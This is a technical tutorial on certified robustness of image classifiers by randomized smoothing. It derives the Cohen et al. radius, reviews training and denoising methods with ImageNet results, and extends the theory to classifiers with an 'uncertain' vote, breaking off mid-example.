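# Certified robustness by randomized smoothing when the classifier may abstain

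## Background: how voting under noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. The winning class's lead is used to compute a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can overturn the vote. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies even to neural networks too large to analyse directly.

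The original theory covers only classifiers that always name a class. Engineers often want a classifier that can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to a classifier that can answer "uncertain" and derives two new guarantees for it. Both rest on a theorem about ordinary classifiers from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

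### Attacks, distances and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign. Other perturbations spread over the whole image and are too faint for a person to notice.

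A guarantee against small changes needs a measure of size. Smoothing with Gaussian noise uses the l2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each input value, add up the squares and take the root. For a perturbation δ of an input with d values,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of l2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A sticker that altered a thousand values by 100 each on the same scale would have a length above 12. The largest radius in their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is 3.0. A certificate in l2 distance therefore protects mostly against faint perturbations, and it probably doesn't cover a conspicuous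 sticker on a stop sign.

Researchers have proposed many defences against such attacks. Most of the early ones withstood the attacks known at the time, but later attacks broke them. Lecuyer and colleagues give two examples. One group proposed model distillation, a way of retraining a network, as a defence, and later work broke it. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but a later attack survived both changes. Defences of this kind are called empirical. A failed attack is weak evidence that such a defence is robust, because a better search may still find an adversarial example.

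A certified defence instead gives a radius for each input, with a proof that covers every perturbation within that radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation these certificates need, still uses this contrast to motivate smoothing. A smoothing certificate is sound, meaning that every perturbation it covers is harmless, but it is not complete, because perturbations it does not cover may also be harmless.

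### The vote and the theorem

Two classifiers are involved, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The base classifier f is the ordinary one, typically a neural network, which takes an input and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g answers by a vote of f over noisy copies of the input. To make a copy, one adds to every input value an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. In symbols,

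g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

A is the class that wins the vote at x, and its vote share p_A is the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of x. B is the strongest other class, with share p_B. These shares are exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so in practice one estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. The theorem allows for this, since it still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

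Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which a share p of the distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. Φ⁻¹(p) is negative when p is below one half, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

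Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0 and 1, so raising the winner's share p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost as much to Φ⁻¹(p_A) as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. The certified radius is large only when f returns the same class for nearly all noisy copies of the input, or when σ is large.

If we know only that p_A exceeds one half, p_B is still at most 1 − p_A. Substituting this bound for p_B simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Many papers, including *RRISE*, state the theorem in this form.

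The guarantee applies only to g, so anyone who certifies an input by voting and then deploys the bare network f has certified nothing about the deployed system. The theorem also shows only that g's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, not that the prediction is correct. If g mistakes a dog for a cat by a wide margin, the certificate for "cat" will have a large radius.

### Why the guarantee holds

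Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, where δ has length r. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, but the base classifier f still gives each point of the input space the same label as before. The vote shares therefore change only because the noise distribution puts different weight on the regions where f gives each label.

Let S be any set of answers, containing one class or several, and let p be the share of votes that fall in S at x. The proof is the same for one class or several, and the guarantees for a classifier that can answer "uncertain" use this freedom. Since p is all we know about f, a bound on how far the share of S can fall after the move must hold for the worst possible layout of labels. In that worst case, S occupies the region that receives the least weight from the new cloud among all regions of the input space that receive weight p from the old cloud.

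Compare the two clouds point by point. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

This expression depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Weight shifts toward points farther in that direction, and moving sideways makes no difference. In the worst case, S therefore lies as far as possible in the opposite direction. It is then a half-space H, which contains every point on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary is placed so that H has weight exactly p under the old cloud.

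No other region with old weight p has less new weight than H. To see this, let S be any other region with old weight p. The part of S outside H and the part of H outside S then have the same old weight, m. Let t be the ratio of new to old density on the boundary of H. The ratio is at least t everywhere outside H, so the part of S outside H has new weight at least t·m. The ratio is at most t everywhere in H, so the part of H outside S has new weight at most t·m. The rest of S and H is the same, so S has at least as much new weight as H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933 and was originally about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

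What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Measure the position s of each noisy copy along the direction of δ, with x at zero. Under the old cloud s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary of H lies at s = σΦ⁻¹(p). Under the new cloud s has mean r and the same standard deviation. The weight behind the boundary is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and hence

share of S at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

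For the opposite direction, apply the same inequality to all the answers outside S, whose share at x is 1 − p. If their share cannot fall too low, the share of S cannot rise too high:

share of S at x + δ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

The theorem follows from these two shift inequalities. Class A's probability starts at p_A and remains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Every other class's probability starts at no more than p_B and rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A is therefore guaranteed to remain the most probable class as long as the first bound exceeds the second. Because Φ is increasing, this holds exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, which simplifies to r < R.

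A second derivation of the same result is easier to remember. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) showed that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Applying Φ to both sides gives the two shift inequalities again. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, A's share can fall by at most r/σ and B's can rise by at most r/σ, so the gap between them closes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which is why the formula contains the factor σ/2. The same bounds are still in regular use, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from them to build a certificate that needs less computation.

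### A worked case

Let σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.19, with the last hundredth of the votes going to other classes. Then Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.19) ≈ −0.878, and

R = 0.125 × (0.842 + 0.878) ≈ 0.215.

The shift inequalities show what happens on the way there.

| Length r of the perturbation | Lowest possible share of A | Highest possible share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.190 |
| 0.100 | 0.671 | 0.316 |
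| 0.200 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| 0.215 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| 0.250 | 0.437 | 0.549 |

The two bounds meet at a radius of 0.215. Beyond that radius B might win, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The shorter formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which omits p_B, gives 0.210. The two values are close because B gets nearly all the votes that A does not.

A certified radius of 0.215 is modest in pixel terms. It allows a change of 55 levels out of 255 in a single value, or about one level in each of the 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts each value by about 64 levels, and its l2 length over a whole CIFAR-10 image is about 14, more than sixty times the certified radius.

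So much noise gives so little protection because nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions perpendicular to the attack. Along the direction of the attack, the noise has standard deviation σ whatever the size of the image, and in the proof, the attack's size matters only relative to σ. The number of input values therefore does not appear in the formula for R.

### How good the bound is

The bound is tight, in a precise and limited sense. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than R there is some base classifier with exactly these vote shares whose smoothed version changes its answer. (They assume that p_A and p_B sum to at most 1, as true shares always do.)

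The proof of the theorem constructs a worst-case classifier. In the worked case, suppose f returns A at every point less than 0.210 ahead of x in the direction of δ, B at every point more than 0.219 ahead, and a third class in the strip between. The noise around x then produces shares of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. If the centre of the noise moves past 0.215, the middle of the strip, B takes the lead. Someone who knows only the vote shares cannot rule out this f, so no formula with the same inputs could certify a larger distance.

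Earlier guarantees fell short of that limit. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first one using differential privacy, a theory of how to randomise a computation on a database so that its output reveals little about any one record. Under its inequalities, a slight change to the input can at most multiply the probability of any output by one constant and add another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved on this with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. They calculated how far the distribution of votes must move before the leading class can change, and compared that with how far a perturbation of a given length can move it.

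Both arguments are valid, but they rely on a general measure of closeness between distributions, whereas the later proof works directly from the worst f. In the worked case, the guarantee of Lecuyer and colleagues is about 0.061 and that of Li and colleagues about 0.173, compared with 0.215 from the later proof. The second calculation is best repeated with the formula in Li and colleagues' own paper, because the appendix of the 2019 paper misprints the outer exponent 1/(1 − α) as 1 − α.

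Tightness means that R is the exact radius for the worst base classifier, which a trained network seldom is. When f is a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues construct an example on the number line where R is far smaller than the true radius. With σ = 1, let f return one class between −0.61 and 0.61 and the other class everywhere else. Less than half of the noise lands in the middle interval wherever it is centred, so g returns the outer class at every point and its true radius is infinite. At zero, however, the outer class gets only 54% of the votes, so the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1.

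Real networks seem to lie in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed its answer within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. These figures are lower limits, since a stronger attack might have succeeded more often. For about half of the images, then, no valid certificate could more than double the radius.

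Certifying a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than its vote shares. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a limit on how fast the scores output by f can change (a Lipschitz condition). With this limit, f cannot jump from one to zero at a boundary as the worst case does, so the bound improves. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) adds further statistics, such as the variance of f under the noise, for models that predict a number. The variance would not help with a vote, because each noisy copy counts as 0 or 1 for a class, and the variance of such a variable is p(1 − p), which the vote share p already determines.

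### Three things called abstention

In the literature, "abstain" refers to at least three different events, and a guarantee about one implies little about the others.

Sampling abstention happens because a program can count only finitely many votes. The procedures of Cohen and colleagues abstain when the votes drawn do not establish which class leads with the required confidence, even though the exact smoothed classifier g may have a definite answer at that input. Drawing more votes usually fixes this. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, their prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also cause sampling abstention by finding a perturbation that leaves the two leading classes almost tied.

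Däubener and colleagues build an "uncertain" class into the classifier. They give f an uncertainty score, which is high when f is likely to be wrong, and a threshold θ. When the score of a noisy copy reaches θ, that copy votes for an extra label v, "uncertain", instead of an ordinary class. This label has its own vote share p_v and can win the vote. If v wins with infinitely many votes, "uncertain" is the true answer of g, so more sampling does not remove it. One can therefore ask how far an attacker would have to move the input to produce or remove this answer, and the shift inequalities apply to p_v just as they do to p_A.

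In the remaining sense, abstaining means refusing any prediction that is not certified to a radius r, which the operator fixes in advance. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest this for settings where a person can handle the refused inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it as the standard use of a certificate. The reasoning depends on distance being symmetric. An attacker may already have altered the input, but if the prediction for that input is certified to radius r and the clean original is less than r away, both must receive the same prediction. A refused input may still be safe, because the certificate is not complete.

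The worked case shows how much these differ. The votes on a hundred noisy copies of its input would split roughly 80 to 19, which is decisive enough for the prediction procedure to answer. The base classifier has no uncertain label, so p_v is zero. Yet an operator who requires a radius of 0.5 must refuse the prediction, because its certified radius is only 0.215.

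## Choosing the base classifier and the noise level

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier f, but a poor one yields tiny certificates, or large ones for wrong answers. By the short formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), f must return the correct class on more than a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies to certify that class out to a radius r. For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, that share is 97.7%.

### Why ordinary training fails

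A network trained on clean photographs rarely gets near such a share. In many dimensions, almost none of a Gaussian cloud lies near its centre. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, and with σ = 0.25 nearly every noisy copy lies at a distance of about 97 from the original. As Cohen and colleagues point out, natural images and noisy images then hardly overlap, so the network has to vote on inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared networks trained with and without noise. Without it, certified accuracy fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure answers correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius of at least r.)

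The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep its label. Training then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, which is −log s(x + ε), where s is the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives to the correct class. What one really wants to raise is the log of the vote share. If the score s stands in for the vote, which is either 0 or 1, that quantity is log E[s(x + ε)]. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

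log E[s(x + ε)] ≥ E[log s(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the loss under noise, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the smooth version of the log vote share. The training noise should match the noise in the vote. When Cohen and colleagues varied the training noise and held the vote noise at σ = 0.50, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

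Lin and colleagues propose a method that requires no noise training. It treats the network as roughly linear around the input, derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities and samples from it. The confidence bound then applies to the approximation and not to the actual votes of f, so their certified accuracies are not comparable with the others given here.

### Adversarial training and denoisers

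SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends noise training by preparing f for the worst directions as well as random ones. For each training image, it searches an l2 ball for a perturbation that misleads the smoothed classifier, then trains f on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Because a count of votes has no gradient for the search to follow, SmoothAdv uses the gradient of f's scores averaged over a few noisy copies. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3.0. Training is slower because the search is repeated for every image on every pass through the training data.

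Both approaches need a network trained specially for smoothing. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so it covers the pair as a single base classifier. With purpose-built denoisers, they certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below the share certified with plain noise training.

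Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% at the same radius without training anything. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise of many strengths. At step t, such a model expects an input of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and α_t shrinks as t grows. Smoothing supplies x + σ · noise. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the expected form if σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so one solves for t, runs the denoiser and classifies the result. A single denoising pass worked better than the long sequence that generates images, probably because every further step adds new noise and destroys information about x.

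Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, so one has to halve a certified radius computed on that scale before comparing it with radii for pixel values from 0 to 1.

Some of the improvement came from the classifier, a large network trained with extra data that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran the method with a smaller classifier, 81.35% accurate on clean images, and certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5. Denoising helps less when the noise is heavy. At radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, fewer than SmoothAdv did.

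### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly adapted the classifier to the denoiser's output. Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, 2024) and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) both fine-tune the classifier on denoised images, but they choose the images differently. Lei and colleagues drop the separate denoiser. They train one network to represent an image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images directly, so certification takes far less computation.

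Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Base classifier | r = 0.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56 | 27 | 20 |
| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 33 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Jang and colleagues (2024) | 71.9 | 39.4 | – |
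| Single network, Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 40 | 29 |

The 74% is the highest figure at radius 0.5, but it was measured on only 100 test images, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. That is too wide to tell whether this kind of fine-tuning is better than the kind that gave 71.9% on 1,000 images. The improvement at large radii since 2022 is clearer. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) report 60.6% at radius 0.5 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, with a method designed to cover small and large radii at once.

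### Setting the noise level

For fixed vote shares, the certified radius is proportional to σ. But the vote shares do not stay fixed, because heavier noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of three noise levels and certified each one with the σ it was trained on. Their certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
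|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The column for r = 0 is ordinary accuracy. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify 12% of images at radius 3.0 but lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points. At radius 0.5 the larger σ does worse, even though the required share of the vote is only 69% instead of 97.7%, because f too often fails to reach even 69% under such heavy noise.

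The zeros have a different cause. With 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. That puts the ceiling at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. (The summary table at the front of the 2019 paper credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which this ceiling rules out. The appendix has the correct value, σ = 1.00.)

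One should therefore fix the radius first and then look for the σ that certifies the most images at that radius. Raising σ eventually reduces the certified radius even for images that f classifies well. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that when a class occupies a bounded region of the input space, its certified radii first grow with σ, then shrink, and then drop to zero as the noise moves most copies out of the region.

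A good σ for one image size may be wrong for another. Suppose an image has twice the height and width, and f begins by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent draws halves the noise's standard deviation, so σ can double without changing the vote shares, which doubles the certified radius. Radii for 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 images are therefore not directly comparable.

### Noise that varies with the input

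Using a single σ for all inputs is a compromise, since the value that gives the largest certified radius differs from image to image. But choosing the best σ separately for each input invalidates the proof, because the shift inequalities compare two noise distributions with the same σ. If the attacker's perturbation δ also changes σ, the votes at x + δ come from a distribution with a different σ, and the inequalities do not apply.

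Sun and colleagues restore the guarantee by requiring σ to be constant near the input. Suppose the rule that selects σ gives the same value everywhere within a distance R_σ of x. Inside that ball the system behaves exactly like a smoothed classifier with one fixed σ, so the ordinary theorem applies there with its own radius R_c. The prediction is safe within the smaller of the two:

R_final = min(R_σ, R_c).

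A second use of smoothing gives R_σ, the radius within which the chosen σ cannot change. A separate network treats the choice among, for example, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 as a classification problem with three classes. Its votes under a fixed noise level, at least as large as the largest candidate, determine both σ and R_σ. The main classifier then votes under the chosen σ. Each certificate is allowed to fail with probability α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α. The argument does not depend on what the labels mean, so it would also work for a base classifier with an "uncertain" label.

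The selecting network is trained using the radius that each candidate σ gives on every training image, computed from only 100 noisy copies. Candidates with larger radii get larger weight, so choosing a slightly inferior σ is penalized only slightly in training. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The measured benefit is narrower than the paper's headline suggests. Its gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are relative improvements over an earlier method with variable noise. The comparison with fixed noise, where the classifier had no fine-tuning, looks different:

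| ImageNet, per cent certified | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Variable σ, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

When the required radius is known, the right fixed σ does better than variable noise at every radius in the table. This is partly because the formula takes a minimum. If the choice of σ is certified only to 0.4, the final radius cannot exceed 0.4, no matter how decisive the main vote is. Variable noise is worth using when one system has to give good ordinary accuracy and also some certificates at radius 2.0.

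### Training for low confidence under attack

All these methods are designed to raise the share of correct votes. When f can label a noisy copy "uncertain", it also matters whether f does so for the copies it would otherwise get wrong, because an uncertain vote does not add to a wrong class's share.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, shapes this behaviour directly. Ordinary adversarial training asks the network to name the correct class with full confidence at every perturbed image. Stutz and colleagues instead let the required confidence fall as the perturbation grows. For each training image, they search for the perturbation δ, within a maximum size η, that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. The target at the perturbed image is then

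λ · (all weight on the correct class) + (1 − λ) · (equal weight on every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/η)^ρ.

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single input value, and the exponent ρ sets how fast confidence falls. The network should assign probability 1 to one class at δ = 0 and equal probability to every class at the edge of the allowed region. Ideally, confidence stays low farther out in the same direction, so that a threshold on confidence also catches attacks larger than those in training.

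This defence is empirical and gives no guarantee by itself. Its usefulness for smoothing also depends on how f responds to random noise, which the training does not control. A random direction in a large image is almost perpendicular to any given attack, so confidence could fall along the attack but stay high on noisy copies. However, noise with σ = 0.25 changes each value far more than the attacks typical of such training, so confidence could also fall on nearly all noisy copies, and "uncertain" might then win the vote on clean images. The only way to find out which happens is to count the votes under the intended noise.

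### Signs of a poor choice

The most direct check is to measure, for each held-out image, the share of noisy copies that f labels correctly. If these shares are exact, the certified accuracy at radius r under the short formula is the fraction of images whose share exceeds Φ(r/σ). An image whose share is below one half cannot get a certificate under that formula, however many samples are drawn.

The whole distribution of these shares is more informative than an average radius. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited radius on every picture of a cat. They also found that training methods which raise the average make the model more robust on easy images but less robust on hard ones.

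When f contains a denoiser, a low share of correct votes may mean that the denoised images look unfamiliar to the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this covariate shift and trace it to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. In the notation used for smoothing, the denoised image equals

x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise),

so a given error in the estimate does more damage when σ is large. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised version rose steadily with σ, both in l2 distance and on a measure of perceived similarity.

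One remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading to the classifier as possible, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the classifier certified 62% of images without fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning with randomly drawn noise, and 74% after fine-tuning with the misleading noise.

Jang and colleagues warn against training on every hard case. At high noise, a denoiser sometimes produces a clear picture of the wrong thing, and training on the original label then teaches the classifier to mislabel it. They therefore leave out denoised images that the classifier does not assign to the correct class, and generate adversarial examples only from photographs whose denoised copies are all classified correctly. When they removed this second condition on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.00, ordinary accuracy fell from 48.1% to 11.2%, close to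 guessing. With that condition in place, leaving misclassified images out of fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 21.9% to 23.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 52.4% to 48.1%.

Looking at some denoised images helps to choose a remedy. If a person can still recognise the object but the classifier cannot, fine-tuning is the natural next step. If the object is no longer recognisable, the noise is too strong for that image, and a smaller σ or a better denoiser is more likely to help. Denoised images may also make the uncertainty score less reliable, because a score tuned on clean photographs may not be high when the classifier errs on denoised ones.

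## Adding an uncertain class and computing the new radii

Däubener and colleagues turn an ordinary classifier into one that can answer "uncertain" without retraining it. They change only how each noisy copy votes, in four steps:

1. Choose an uncertainty score u, which assigns a number u(z) to every point z of the input space. The entropy of the network's class probabilities is one such score, and low confidence or a narrow margin between the two likeliest classes can serve as well.
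2. Choose a threshold θ and keep it fixed for all inputs.
3. Replace f by a classifier f* that has one more label, v, for "uncertain". Set f*(z) = f(z) if u(z) < θ, and f*(z) = v if u(z) ≥ θ.
4. Let the noisy copies vote with f* instead of f, so that g can return an ordinary class or v.

They call f* an uncertainty-equipped classifier. (A score exactly equal to θ counts as confident in one of their definitions and as uncertain in the next. This matters only for scores that take few distinct values, and either choice is sound if one sticks to it.)

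If θ is higher than every possible score, v gets no votes and f* is the same as f. Lowering θ moves votes from the original classes to v, never from one original class to another. Let q_A and q_B be the vote shares of the two leading classes under f, and let p_A, p_B and p_v be the corresponding shares under f*. No original class has a larger share under f* than under f, and p_v equals the total share the original classes lose.

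Adding the uncertain class can change the winner if A loses a larger share of its votes than B does. Suppose A leads B by 0.45 to 0.40, and f is uncertain on a quarter of the copies it assigned to A but on none of those it assigned to B. A's share then drops to 0.34 and B wins. Comparing the old radius R with the new ones therefore makes sense only for inputs where A wins both with and without the uncertain class.

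### Rejection happens inside the vote

Each noisy copy gets its own score, and g does not use the score of the clean image x. A network can be confident on x but uncertain on most noisy copies of it, in which case g returns "uncertain".

The proof of the smoothing theorem requires every point of the input space to keep its label when the attacker moves x. The classifier f* meets this requirement because its label at z depends only on z. If an engineer lowers θ for images whose votes look contested, or scores each copy by how much it disagrees with the other copies, the labels also depend on x. Moving x then changes them, and the shift inequalities no longer apply. The score may be random, because Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for random as well as deterministic f. It can come from a method such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass,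 as long as the probability of each label depends only on z.

One can also reject once, after the vote. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) assigns a class to every pixel of an image and leaves a pixel blank when its winning class has a vote share of τ or less, where τ is at least one half. This rule depends on how divided the vote is, whereas the votes for v depend on how uncertain f is on single copies. If 60% of the copies go to A and 40% to B, all with low uncertainty scores, v gets no votes, but a rule with τ = 0.75 leaves the pixel blank.

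Rejecting after the vote also guarantees less than it may seem to. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues states that a labelled pixel keeps its label under perturbations of length up to σΦ⁻¹(τ), but the proof shows only that the same class keeps more than half of the votes. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ) is 0.169. If the winning class starts with a share of 0.76, a perturbation of length 0.008 can bring its share below 0.75 and make the classifier abstain on that pixel.

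In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022) reject individual copies, as f* does, using a separately trained network. Their smoothed classifier, however, has no "uncertain" answer. As Däubener and colleagues explain, the rejected copies only improve the estimate of the runner-up's share, lowering its upper bound from 1 − p_A to 1 − p_A − p_v.

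### The two radii

Suppose that A wins the vote under f*. An operator may want to know how far an attacker can move the input before g either changes its class or becomes uncertain. The consistent-and-confident radius answers this:

R_CC = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_max)),

where p_max is the largest share of any label other than A, v included. This needs no new proof, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including f*, with v as one more rival to A.

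For other uses, an "uncertain" answer is acceptable and only a confident error is dangerous. A car that becomes uncertain about a stop sign can slow down or alert the driver, but a car that confidently reads a yield sign will probably do neither. The no-confident-label-change radius is meant to tell how far the attacker must move the input to produce such an error:

R_NCL = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

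Here B is the strongest ordinary class other than A. To derive the formula, treat A and v as a single answer in the shift inequalities. After a perturbation of length r,

combined share of A and v ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − r/σ),

share of B ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

The first bound exceeds the second exactly when r < R_NCL. Däubener and colleagues state both radii only for inputs where an ordinary class wins. If v wins, neither formula applies because there is no class prediction to certify.

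R_CC is never larger than R_NCL. The formula for R_NCL replaces p_A with p_A + p_v, which is no smaller, and p_max with p_B, which is no larger. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, neither replacement can shrink the radius. The two radii are equal only when v gets no votes, and then both equal R.

R is never larger than R_NCL either, provided A wins both votes. The classes other than A and v have at most the total share under f* that they had under f, so p_A + p_v is at least q_A. No single rival class has gained votes, so p_B is at most q_B.

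R_CC can be larger or smaller than R. The uncertain class takes votes from A and adds a competing class, which both tend to make R_CC smaller. But it also takes votes from B, which tends to make R_CC larger and can outweigh the other two effects.

### Two inputs worked through

The table gives the vote shares for two inputs, both with σ = 0.25, before and after adding v. For the contested input, which is the earlier worked case, f assigns 80% of the noisy copies to A. For the clear input, it assigns 99% to A.

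| Input | Base classifier | A | v | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | f | 0.80 | – | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Contested | f* | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Clear | f | 0.99 | – | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Clear | f* | 0.96 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

For the contested input, v is now the strongest rival to A, so p_max = 0.13. For R_NCL, the combined share of A and v is 0.90. R is 0.215, as before, and the new radii are:

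R_CC = 0.125 × (0.739 + 1.126) ≈ 0.233

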